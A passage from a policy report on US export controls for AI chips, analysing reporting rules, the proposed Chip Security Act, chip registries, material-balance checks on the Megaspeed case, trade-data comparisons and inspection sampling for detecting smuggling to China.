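The rule's summary refers only to "certain reporting requirements". BIS gives the details in separate instructions on its website, under the heading "Exclusion Note Submission", and warns that they may change. How useful the reports are will depend largely on those details. A form that lists each chip's serial number and installation address would let an inspector check the site a year later, whereas one with only the buyer's name and the number of servers would add little to what is already on the invoice. The reports' usefulness also depends on whether anyone has to report again when the buyer moves the chips.

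An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia has a lot to lose by smuggling, so a lighter requirement for such companies makes sense. But a smuggler can also set up a company in the United States, and CBS News has found Chinese-owned US companies passing chips on to Southeast Asia. How safe the exclusion is therefore depends on the checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security requires chip exporters and data centres to make on their customers' direct and indirect ownership.

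The other main part of the rule concerns remote access. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Data centres therefore had little reason under export law to record who rented their chips. They now have a strong reason, even if they had no part in the original export, because the rule requires a licence to serve Chinese companies above its computing threshold.

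Data centres that already sell this much computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS is in effect asking them to report themselves. An operator that needs new chips has a strong reason to comply, but one that already has all it wants has less to lose by keeping quiet. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the rule's claims about the legal status of past deployments contestable. An operator that fears trouble over its past customers may hesitate to send BIS a list of them.

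Governments in the five countries have their own reason to ask questions, because BIS warns that it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. Two days after BIS released the rule for public inspection, Malaysia said that its data centres must comply with the US rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

### The Chip Security Act

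The Chip Security Act, which is not yet law, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. A House committee voted 42–0 for the bill in March 2026, and the proposal has since become part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill. The most detailed recent version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026) offered in June.

When Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, it would have required a company with an export licence to tell BIS promptly if it got credible information that a chip was not at its declared location, had gone to a different user, or had been the target of tampering. In Huizenga's version, the final regulation only "may include" a duty to report when a check fails to rule out that a chip has gone to a forbidden destination.

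That one word could decide how useful the law is. The Commerce Department could require location checks on every exported chip without requiring companies to report failed checks. BIS would then be in much the same position as the DEA was when McKesson filed no suspicious order reports from West Virginia.

If the department includes the duty, it must allow companies "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism before they report. Some delay is sensible, because a broken network connection can look like a missing chip. But a one-month grace period would have covered the entire alleged three-week surge in the Supermicro-linked case.

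Huizenga's definition of a "chip security mechanism" is also broader than the name suggests. It includes remote signals that confirm a chip's location, on-site audits and inventories, and periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for. Attestations are self-reports, and the amendment accepts them only from US-headquartered companies, their subsidiaries and others that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable. US-headquartered companies must also certify that they keep secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. These conditions probably exclude shell companies, but a dishonest manager at a trusted company could still sign a false attestation.

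The amendment excludes chips inside the United States. A chip sold to a supposedly American straw buyer, like those that Gong's network allegedly used, would not need a security mechanism until the smuggler exported it, and the smuggler would be unlikely to install one. Chip designers could close this gap by putting the same software on every chip they sell, but the amendment doesn't require this. It also doesn't cover chips already abroad unless someone reexports or transfers them.

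The text also allows, but does not require, the Commerce Secretary to create a chip registry. The department could keep a record of each product's location and current end user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in the product's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or export. The list does not expressly mention buyers, though officials could argue that a buyer is "involved" in a sale.

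After enactment, the department would have 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finish them, so companies would have some time to prepare. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the proposal would be due in late September 2027 and the final rule at the end of that year.

### Designing a better report

In its 2025 report on smuggling, CNAS proposed a notification requirement and drafted a regulation for it. Notification is lighter than licensing because a company informs BIS of a deal but doesn't have to wait for permission. How much BIS learns depends on which sellers in the supply chain have to notify it. If only the first exporter does, BIS would know about a sale to a distributor in Singapore but not about the distributor's resale in Malaysia.

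A registry records each new holder of a chip, and chain-of-custody liability makes the last recorded holder responsible if the chip goes missing. The table compares the November report with simple versions of these designs.

| Choice | November 2026 exclusion report | Notification by the first exporter | Registry | Registry with custody liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Exporter, reexporter or transferor | Exporter | Every holder | Every holder |
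| Per chip or per order? | Depends on BIS's instructions | Per order | Per chip | Per chip |
| When? | Depends on BIS's instructions | At export | At each transfer and on disposal | The same, plus regular stock statements |
| One party or both? | Company passing the chips on | Seller | Both | Both, and the old holder stays liable until the new one confirms |
| Who sees the pooled data? | BIS | BIS | Regulator | Regulator, with limited answers for sellers |

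Reporting each chip is better than reporting each order, because a record of "64 servers" sold to a customer in Malaysia can't be used to trace an H100 found in Shenzhen back to its buyer. Server makers already put serial numbers on their invoices, so the extra work is mostly sending those numbers to the regulator.

The choice between transfer reports and periodic reports is harder. A periodic report may arrive months after a surge, while a transfer report arrives within days, but only if someone admits to the transfer. A registry of transfers alone would have missed the servers that Company-1 allegedly sent to China. With regular stock statements, Company-1 would have had to keep claiming that it still had the servers, and inspectors could have checked each claim.

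The opioid record is a strong reason to let sellers see at least some of the pooled data. A seller about to ship 500 chips to a new customer would want to know whether that customer has bought 5,000 elsewhere, or whether another seller has just refused it. A shared list of refusals would have to include the people behind each order, because a list of company names would not have caught English's alleged second attempt.

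### What a Danish tax experiment suggests

An unusually good experiment gives some support to having both parties report. Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues (*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, 2011) worked with the Danish tax authority on a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters warning that an audit was likely or certain.

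Danish employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax authority. Auditors found that people had failed to declare well under 1% of this kind of income, but roughly 40% of income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment. The letters and earlier audits made people declare more of their self-reported income, but had no effect on income that a third party already reported.

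People who earn self-reported income may differ from those who earn only wages, so the type of report doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap. But the gap is very large, and the same taxpayers often had both kinds of income. Auditors also miss some cheating, so the true rate of cheating on self-reported income was probably higher. Chip buyers probably wouldn't report much more honestly than Danish taxpayers did when nobody else reported on them.

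The number of chips a company receives is most like wages, because the supplier also reports it. If the supplier reports 1,000 chips with their serial numbers, the buyer can hardly claim to have received 600. What happens to the chips afterwards is more like self-employment income, because only the holder reports that they are still in storage, that a few hundred have broken down, or that some have moved to another building. Regulators should therefore get a second report on these events where they can, from a scrap dealer, repair company or landlord, and spend most of their audits on the claims that nobody else can confirm.

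Two matching reports are strong evidence only if the parties are independent. A Danish bank has little to gain from hiding a customer's interest income, and a large employer can't easily get its whole payroll department to lie, but a shell company set up to receive smuggled chips will confirm whatever its owner wants.

### One resale under two designs

A hypothetical sale shows how much the design of reporting rules matters. A US server maker sells 64 servers, each with eight H100s, to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells them to a reseller in Malaysia, which sends 40 to China and the other 24 to a real data centre in Johor. The example ignores licences to isolate the effect of reporting.

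| Event | Weak design: first seller files a quarterly total | Strong design: both parties report each chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January: maker sells 64 servers to distributor | Maker reports 64 servers by the end of April | Maker lists 512 serial numbers and distributor confirms them |
| 25 January: distributor sells them to reseller | No report | Both confirm; reseller is now liable for 512 chips |
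| 5 February: 24 servers go to Johor | No report | Data centre confirms 192 chips; reseller remains liable for 320 |
| 12 February: 40 servers go to China | No report | No report; 320 chips still appear under reseller's name |
| 30 June: half-year stock statement | No statement due | Reseller must account for 320 chips |

Under the weak design, the maker's report is accurate, and no other report contradicts it. BIS can ask the distributor for its invoices if it becomes suspicious, but nothing in the reported data would give it a reason to ask.

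Under the strong design, the reseller has to give a false account of the 40 missing servers by the end of June. It can claim that the Johor data centre bought all 64 servers, but the data centre has confirmed only 24. It can report the missing chips as scrap, but then a scrap dealer has to confirm receiving 320 H100s, and scrapping nearly new chips would be unusual. Or it can say that the servers are still in its warehouse. That claim may go unchallenged for a while, but BIS could visit the warehouse and ask why 40 expensive servers have been idle for nearly five months.

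The reseller's best option is to set up a second company, report selling the 40 servers to it, and have it confirm all 320 serial numbers. The two reports would match, so the registry would show no discrepancy even though the chips are in China. To catch this, BIS would have to notice that a new company with no data centre has acquired 320 chips, or inspect the company.

Liability doesn't fully solve this problem either. At about $23,000 a chip, the price in Hsu's order from Lenovo, the missing 320 chips would be worth around $7.4 million. A shell company with a few thousand dollars in the bank can ignore a fine of that size. Liability would work better if the reseller bore part of it when the buyer turned out to be a shell, since the reseller would then have a reason to check its customers. A deposit before the sale could have a similar effect.

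Even the strongest reporting design needs inspections. But it turns a resale that would otherwise be hidden into a few claims about particular chips, and a smuggler who wants all those claims to match has to recruit accomplices or create companies.

### The objections

Companies' most serious objection is probably about trade secrets. A complete registry would show how much computing power each AI developer has and where it keeps it, which rivals, thieves and foreign spies would like to know. Huizenga's amendment extends the confidentiality provision of the existing export control law to the new information, and requires the department to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops stronger mechanisms. These protections limit what officials may publish, but hackers could still break into the database.

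Letting sellers query the pooled data can also expose their rivals' sales, because there are so few sellers. Suppose a customer buys from only two server makers. If one has sold it 3,000 chips and learns from the registry that the customer owns 5,000, that maker knows its rival sold the other 2,000. DEA officials had the same worry about their lookup tool. The registry could instead give sellers a broad range, or only warn them when a purchase looks out of proportion to the customer's known data centres. Either option would be less informative than an exact total, but still much better than what sellers have now.

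Foreign privacy law is a weaker objection to inventory reports. A serial number and the address of a data centre are not usually personal data. The names of contact people may be, and a usage report that identifies individual customers raises harder questions. Some countries also have data localisation laws, which require companies to keep certain data within the country. Huizenga's text requires the department to explain how its regulations would work under such laws and to be flexible where necessary. As a compromise, companies could keep the records in the country and let inspectors search them there. But if a serial number in Malaysia had been copied from a chip in Thailand, no one would notice unless the two countries compared their lists.

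Cost is easier to estimate. If recording and confirming each transfer takes both parties $5 worth of work, and a chip changes hands four times, the total is 4 × 2 × $5 = $40, or less than 0.2% of the $23,000 that Hsu's chips cost. Even five times that amount would be under 1%. Site audits would cost more, and the burden would be greater for a small reseller than for Supermicro, because the reseller has fewer sales to cover the cost of new software and staff.

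The cost also depends on how clearly the government explains its rules. In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) finds that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement more and engaging less with industry. The DEA's experience with suspicious order reports suggests that this is a poor combination for a new reporting system.

The industry's main worry is lost sales. In comments on an earlier set of chip rules, SIA (2024), the US semiconductor industry's trade association, said overseas markets account for 75% of US chip sales and argued that companies need this revenue to pay for research and new factories. There are also worries in buyer countries such as Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. CNA cites analysts who warn that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the sector's growth there.

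The 75% figure covers all kinds of chips, most of which would not be in an AI chip registry. It also measures the industry's sales abroad, not what reporting would cost it. Some customers might well switch to Chinese chips to avoid giving information to the US government. Huizenga's amendment accounts for this risk by requiring the department to assess foreign competition every year. The department can waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on US companies, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. It can also recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, which might open closed markets.

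Without a reporting option, many buyers would need a licence, which takes longer and may be refused. The November rule already makes reporting the easier option for US-headquartered companies. If BIS offered the same option to foreign companies that agreed to serial-number reports and inspections, honest data centres in Malaysia might buy chips more easily than they do today. Some sales would still be lost, but some of those would have been to customers who could not say where the chips were going.

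## Which comparisons of the data would show that chips are missing?

Even if both sides of every sale reported each chip, BIS would still have to decide which numbers to compare. The best-developed method comes from nuclear inspection, where officials check whether a plant can account for all its uranium and plutonium.

### The material balance

A material balance adds up what a site should contain and subtracts what inspectors find there:

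unaccounted-for chips = opening stock + receipts − declared removals − stock found at the end.

Declared removals are the chips that the company says it sold, returned or scrapped. If a data centre starts the year with 1,000 chips, receives 500, reports scrapping 20 and ends the year with 1,450, then 30 chips are unaccounted for. The figure for receipts should come from the supplier's records and the final count from an inspector, not from the company.

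An honest nuclear plant rarely gets exactly zero, because plutonium in pipes and powders is hard to measure. Inspectors therefore estimate how far an honest balance would typically stray from zero. This typical error is the standard deviation, written σ. If the errors in the four terms are independent,

σ = √(σ²opening + σ²receipts + σ²removals + σ²found).

Inspectors then choose an alarm threshold. If they investigate every balance above 1.645σ, about 5% of honest plants will set off the alarm. At 3σ only about 0.1% will, but thieves can take more before the alarm goes off.

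Chips are easier to measure than plutonium because an inspector can count them. The errors come mostly from record-keeping. Some chips are being shipped or repaired at the end of the year, and one clerk may count servers where another counts chips. A regulator that has serial numbers can trace most of these errors one at a time and list the specific chips that are missing, but if it has only totals, it has to guess how large the honest errors are.

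### The gap at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose chips Nvidia audited in late 2025, is the best public example. It started in 2023, so its opening stock was zero, and no public record shows that it sold, returned or scrapped any chips. With its reported imports and Nvidia's count, the balance is

0 + 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000 unaccounted-for chips.

Nobody has published a figure for the normal error in such a balance. If the standard deviation of that error (σ) is 3% of receipts, or about 4,100 chips, the gap is about 12σ. The table shows the probability that losses of different sizes would set off an alarm.

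| Chips actually missing | In standard deviations | Chance of an alarm at 1.645σ (6,700 chips) | Chance of an alarm at 3σ (12,200 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 12% | 0.6% |
| 13,400 | 3.3 | 95% | 61% |
| 50,000 | 12 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

A loss of 2,000 chips, worth $68 million at Megaspeed's average import price of about $34,000 a chip, would be practically undetectable. But a company that lost 2,000 chips every quarter for two years would be 16,000 short, or nearly 4σ on a balance of this size. Regulators should therefore keep a running balance from a company's first purchase as well as a yearly one.

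Clerical errors are very unlikely to explain a gap of 50,000, which would exceed 3σ even if the normal error were 12% of receipts. But σ measures only random errors, and several innocent explanations are single mistakes that can be any size, such as a forgotten warehouse.

| Innocent explanation | How much of the gap it could explain | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips were in warehouses that the first count left out | All of it | A count of the warehouses by serial number |
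| Chips arrived after the count | Perhaps 17,500 | The date of each site visit |
| Servers entered Malaysia, then moved to Indonesia, and the import data count them twice | Unknown | Serial numbers on both customs entries |
| Megaspeed lawfully sold or returned some chips | Unknown | Confirmation from whoever received them |
| Someone converted servers or racks into chips incorrectly | Unknown | A separate balance for each chip model |

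The import figure may count some chips twice because it combines Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. It may also include chips that arrived after Nvidia's count. Megaspeed imported a shipment of at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), which cites a later Bloomberg report. If the import total includes that shipment and Nvidia made its count before it arrived, about 32,500 chips remain unaccounted for, and the gap is still 8σ.

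Nvidia says the other chips were in warehouses, but leaving that many unused would have been expensive. Most of the chips from Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, had arrived more than six months earlier. If a chip is useful for five years, leaving 50,000 of them in boxes for six months wastes a tenth of their value, or about $170 million. This cost makes Nvidia's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because data centre construction is sometimes delayed.

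Comparing the chips imported with the chips seen, model by model, makes the case odder. Cryptopolitan reports that more than half of the imported chips were Blackwells, but that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. The table assumes that "a few thousand" means 5,000.

| Chip generation | Imported | Catalogued | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | Over 68,000 | About 5,000 | Over 63,000 missing |
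| Older chips | Under 68,000 | About 81,000 | Over 13,000 too many |
| All | 136,000 | 86,000 | 50,000 missing |

Megaspeed can't have had more older chips than it acquired, so at least one of these figures is wrong or incomplete. Customs data may have missed some older chips, for instance if Megaspeed bought them from a local distributor that had imported them. In that case, more Blackwells are missing than the overall gap suggests. Or the second-hand account may misstate Bloomberg's numbers. Two errors can partly cancel out in a total, which is a good reason to report chips by model.

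Accounts also differ on what Nvidia counted. Stanciuc describes the 50,000 as a shortfall in Nvidia's count of chips *sold* to Megaspeed through hardware partners. Such a gap in the sales records would be less surprising, because so many of Nvidia's sales are indirect. But Epoch AI's smuggling estimate quotes a Bloomberg passage about servers and racks that Nvidia catalogued "across the sites", so the shortfall seems more likely to be in the physical count.

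The November shipment is also suspicious because Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Comparing a seller's list of banned customers with import records takes almost no analysis, and here it would have produced a match worth $787 million. The servers may have come from a partner that had bought the chips before the ban. It is harder to explain why Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and had been told that it did not.

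### What investigators have concluded about Megaspeed

The US investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, when the Commerce Department's monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). Of the public accounts of chip cases, this comes closest to describing an investigation that began with data analysis, but the departments did not say which data they used. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive at the time. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

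Singapore had started its own investigation in February 2025, partly into possible "false declarations in relation to the purchase of servers". According to the Associated Press's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), Singapore's authorities suspected Huang of playing down her role at the company but concluded they had too little evidence that she had committed a crime.

On 23 November 2026, the US government added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Organisations on the list need a licence to receive US goods and technology, and the government usually refuses to grant one, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that BIS based the decision on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that diversion had occurred. Nobody has announced criminal charges against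 Megaspeed. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reported on 24 November that the investigations in both countries were continuing.

Megaspeed told the Associated Press that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and that the media claims about it lack verifiable evidence. It has hired outside lawyers to run an internal investigation.

Much of the evidence in its favour comes from Nvidia's site visits. Nvidia was checking one of its own large customers, so an independent count would be much more convincing.

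### Comparing two countries' trade figures

Mirror trade statistics compare one country's recorded exports with another's recorded imports. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 95,000 AI chips at Megaspeed's average price.

Smuggling could produce such a gap. A smuggler in Malaysia has good reason to declare a false destination or misdescribe the goods when a shipment leaves. The Chinese importer has less reason to lie, since selling the chips is legal in China. But much of the gap may come from the rules for recording trade rather than from smuggling.

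China records imports by country of origin, which is where the goods were made. Malaysia records exports by the last destination the exporter knows of. Suppose a factory in Penang builds an ordinary server and sells it to a distributor in Hong Kong, who sells it on to a company in Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, and China records an import from Malaysia. Both records are correct, but the server adds to the gap between the two countries' figures. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may also be missing from Malaysia's figures. Import values usually include freight and insurance, unlike export values, but that normally accounts for a few percent, which is far too little to explain why one figure is six times the other.

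The same rules can hide real diversion. If someone smuggles a Taiwanese-made server to China through Malaysia and the importer reports its origin correctly, the Chinese figures count it as an import from Taiwan, and the Malaysian gap does not change. The size of the gap therefore doesn't reliably show whether smuggling took place.

Analysts could learn more by including trade that passes through third countries. Hong Kong, for example, publishes its re-exports by origin and destination. If those figures showed, say, $2.5 billion of Malaysian-made servers going on to mainland China, the unexplained gap would shrink to $0.7 billion. Analysts could also watch for sudden changes in the gap. The rules for recording trade change little from month to month, so a gap that tripled just before a new export restriction would be more suspicious than one that had always been large.

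Company accounts have a similar problem. TechPowerUp reports that Nvidia, when questioned about its large revenue from Singapore, said the figure reflected where it sent the bills and that most of the products went elsewhere. Comparing that revenue with Singapore's imports would therefore make a large number of chips look missing when they had never been sent there.

Records of individual shipments avoid some of these problems because they can list the sender, the recipient and the goods. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats using public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight chips. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named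 in the documents, so it would have missed mislabelled shipments like those in Operation Gatekeeper.

### Duplicate serial numbers and repair records

A search for duplicate serial numbers in a chip registry will produce some innocent matches, since a buyer may register a chip a few days before the seller removes it from its own list. The regulator should therefore wait a short time before flagging a match.

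The search fails if the smuggler moves a label to a replica instead of copying it, as Sun and another broker allegedly did in the Supermicro-linked case. The registry would then list each number once, at the address of the replica, while the real server ran in China without its label. An inspector can detect the swap by using software to read the serial number stored in the chip, since a sticker is much easier to copy than a number stored in hardware.

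Repair requests may reveal where a diverted chip is. If a company in Malaysia is the registered holder of a chip and someone in Shenzhen asks for a replacement, the maker knows whom to question. A lack of repair requests can also be suspicious. If 2% of chips in use need a warranty replacement each year, a company that runs 5,000 chips should make about 100 claims and is extremely unlikely to make none. A company with 50 chips should make about one and has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of making none, so the comparison is useful only for large buyers.

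Smugglers can avoid this check as well. Their customers in China can use independent repair shops, and a front company can keep a few chips and send in the broken ones. Honest companies may also have few claims because they keep spares or have not yet switched their servers on.

Megaspeed's repair records may still be useful. Nvidia says that Commerce has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components since the ban, so there should be a record of what Megaspeed asked for. Now that Megaspeed is on the Entity List, BIS could require the serial number and location of each broken chip before it licenses another part.

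A data centre can download a driver once and install it offline on thousands of machines, so a record of the download would be little help in working out how many chips the customer has or where they are. Software updates would provide a more regular signal if every chip had to contact Nvidia to get one.

### Unusual buyers and hidden owners

A regulator can compare each buyer with others of the same type, as with the pharmacies in the opioid data. It could divide a company's purchases by the data centre power it has rented, or look for sudden growth. Megaspeed would have stood out because it became the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia in less than three years.

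But some honest companies also look strange. CoreWeave went from mining cryptocurrency to being one of the largest AI cloud companies in the United States within a few years, so a search for unlikely newcomers would surely have flagged it. Comparing buyers with each other also works less well for chips than for pharmacies because there are few large chip buyers. West Virginia had many pharmacies of about the same size, but hardly any companies in Southeast Asia have bought 100,000 chips.

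The timing of purchases can also mislead. Cryptopolitan reports that Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for the region was due to start. A smuggler would hurry to buy before that date, but so would an honest cloud company that wanted to avoid months of paperwork. The surge is a reason to check where the chips went, but it is little evidence of whether the buyer is honest.

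Ownership data can show that several small buyers are really one large buyer. An analyst links companies that share a director, address, phone number or bank account, and adds up each group's purchases. Suppose a seller visits any customer that orders more than eight servers, the limit Taiwanese prosecutors described. Seven sister companies could order eight each and receive 56 servers, or 448 chips, without a visit. The seven companies that BIS put on the Entity List in November are registered in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, so even an honest seller might not have realised some of them were connected.

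Such connections are also easily disputed. One of the seven on the list, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, a Megaspeed customer. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. A customer can have close business ties to a smuggler without taking part in the smuggling.

Tracing the owners takes a lot of work. For The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, reporters combined shipment records and business registrations with site visits in four countries. The addresses they visited included a nearly empty office in Singapore and a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur. Megaspeed was formerly 7Road International and grew out of a Chinese gaming company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. C4ADS found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, while Nvidia has said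 Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders.

Smugglers can hide behind nominees, people who lend their names as directors or shareholders. False links between companies are also common, because thousands of unrelated companies may use the same registration agent's address. Ownership may determine whether a company needs a licence, but it does not show that chips are missing, since a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia could still have every chip it bought.

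### Power and floor space

Chips in use need electricity, so a regulator can compare a company's declared stock with the power it rents. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip servers at up to 10.2 kilowatts with H100s and about 14.3 kilowatts with the newer B200s, or about 1.3 and 1.8 kilowatts per chip. If half of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were H100s and half were B200s, running them all at full power would take about 210 megawatts, before cooling.

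*Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Bridge Data Centers, a landlord in Malaysia, ended its contract with Megaspeed and gave 68.4 megawatts of Megaspeed's capacity to another customer. That capacity would have powered about a third of the chips. Megaspeed also used other data centres, and adding up all its contracts would show whether it ever had enough capacity to run the rest. The regulator should get the contracts from the landlords, because the defendants in the Supermicro-linked case allegedly produced false leases.

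Meter readings can reveal a change after an inspection because they show what a site actually runs, while its rented capacity shows only what it could run. Tom's Hardware mentions an accusation that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips on. If that happened, the sites' power use should have dropped soon after the auditors left.

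However, a determined smuggler can fake the power use by running old servers or even heaters. Matching the consumption of 1,000 H100s running all year would take about 11 million kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $1.1 million, about 5% of what the chips cost at the price in Hsu's order. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the machines in addition to checking the power readings.

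Honest companies may also have more idle chips now, which would cause more false alarms. In late 2025, a company had little apparent reason to leave tens of thousands of new chips in boxes. A year later this is less strange, because unsold servers have been piling up and rental prices have been falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. A power test that rarely flagged honest companies in 2025 may flag many of them in 2026.

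Floor space is a weaker check on stored chips. In boxed eight-chip servers, 50,000 chips would take up 6,250 boxes, which could fit in one large warehouse. Renting such a warehouse doesn't prove that a company has the chips, because the boxes could be empty.

### Chips that turn up in Chinese contracts

Analysts can also start with purchases in China and work backwards. Chinese universities and government bodies publish many of their purchasing contracts, and some of these name restricted chips. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (C4ADS, 2026) reports at least 56 such chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts dated between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the suppliers were companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

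Costello (2026), at the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies involved in buying restricted chips. Many of the records named the Nvidia products openly.

These records are strong evidence that institutions in China have continued to seek restricted chips and in many cases have got them, but poor evidence of how many chips they got. The 56 chips and the 50 shipments that C4ADS found come to perhaps 450 chips, while Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling is in the hundreds of thousands. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total. Private companies don't have to publish their purchases, and a public buyer can write "AI server" in the contract instead of naming the chip.

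The presence of a chip also doesn't prove that someone smuggled it recently. When Reuters found restricted chips in Chinese tenders in 2024, it could not determine whether the 11 sellers had bought them before the United States tightened its rules in November 2023. Nvidia said that the products had been widely available before the restrictions. Nvidia could lawfully sell the A800 and H800 in China until late 2023, so those models may come from old stock. The H100 is more suspicious because the United States restricted it before Nvidia was shipping it in large numbers.

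Contracts seldom contain serial numbers, so investigators usually can't look up a chip's last lawful holder. They can, however, search other records for a supplier's name. For an earlier investigation with the *New York Times*, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and searched trade data for likely suppliers. In the trade data, it found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted chips from Taiwan and had also shipped out similar hardware. With a chip registry, a BIS analyst could immediately check whether that company still claimed to have the servers.

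### How many flags would be false?

All these comparisons will flag some honest companies. Suppose 2,000 companies buy AI chips and 1% of them, or 20, divert some. A test that catches 80% of diverters and wrongly flags 5% of honest buyers will produce

20 × 0.80 = 16 true flags and 1,980 × 0.05 = 99 false flags.

Only 16 of the 115 flagged companies, or 14%, are diverting chips.

A second, equally accurate test removes most of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first test's. Of the companies that failed the first test, about 13 of the 16 diverters also fail the second, but only about five of the 99 honest companies do. As a result, 72% of the companies that fail both tests are diverting chips. However, the regulator misses seven of the 20 diverters instead of four.

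The tests' errors often won't be independent. An honest company with thousands of servers still in boxes may use too little power for its reported chip count and also have suspiciously few repairs. If half of the honest companies that fail one test also fail the other, the second test removes only half of the false flags, far fewer than it would if the errors were independent.

| Whom the regulator flags | Diverters flagged, of 20 | Honest companies flagged, of 1,980 | Share of flags that are true |
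|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that fail one test | 16 | 99 | 14% |
| Companies that fail both, with independent errors | 13 | 5 | 72% |
| Companies that fail both, with related errors | 13 | 50 | 21% |
| Companies that fail either, with independent errors | 19 | 193 | 9% |

Tests work better together when honest companies fail them for different reasons. Power use is therefore better combined with hidden ownership than with repair records. Power use and repairs both depend on whether the servers are running, while the identity of a company's directors does not.

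The regulator can also prioritize some flags over others. The number of chips at stake matters as much as the probability that they are missing, because a few very large cases dominate the known allegations. A 10% chance that 50,000 chips are missing is an expected loss of 5,000 chips, while a 72% chance that 200 are missing is an expected loss of 144. If BIS has enough staff for only one visit, it should visit the company that may be missing 50,000 chips, even though that company is probably innocent.

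## How many chips must be checked before the reports can be trusted?

Suppose BIS does send inspectors to a company with a suspicious gap. The company reports 10,000 chips at one site, and the inspectors have two days. They can't test every machine in that time, so they need to know how many to test and how confident a clean result should make them in the company's report.

### The sampling rule

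Let f be the fraction of the reported chips that are missing. If an inspector picks one chip at random from the company's list, the chance that it is in place is 1 − f. With n random picks from a large stock, the chance that all of them are in place is (1 − f)ⁿ, so

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the chips are missing, 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 1% are missing, it takes 299 checks. In general, 95% confidence takes about 3 ÷ f checks, where f is the fraction of chips missing.

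If 1% of the chips are missing, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding a gap, and this number is almost the same for a stock of 20,000 chips as for one of 200,000. But smugglers can hide more easily inside large companies, because the same loss is a smaller share of a larger stock. A loss of 200 chips is 1% of 20,000 but only 0.1% of 200,000, and finding a gap that small with the same 95% chance takes 2,995 checks. The regulator should first decide how many missing chips it is willing to overlook, then work out the missing share, f, for each company. Very small sites need somewhat fewer checks than the formula suggests, because an inspector never checks the same chip twice. If five chips are missing from a site with 100, 45 checks are enough.

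The formula also assumes that each pick is independent, but chips are usually installed eight to a server and diverted as whole servers. An inspector who opens eight servers and checks all 64 chips has therefore made only eight independent checks. If 5% of the servers are missing, the chance of detecting it is 34% (1 − 0.95⁸), far below the 95% that 59 independent checks would give. Inspectors should pick servers at random and count each one as a single check.

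### When the chip in the rack is a fake

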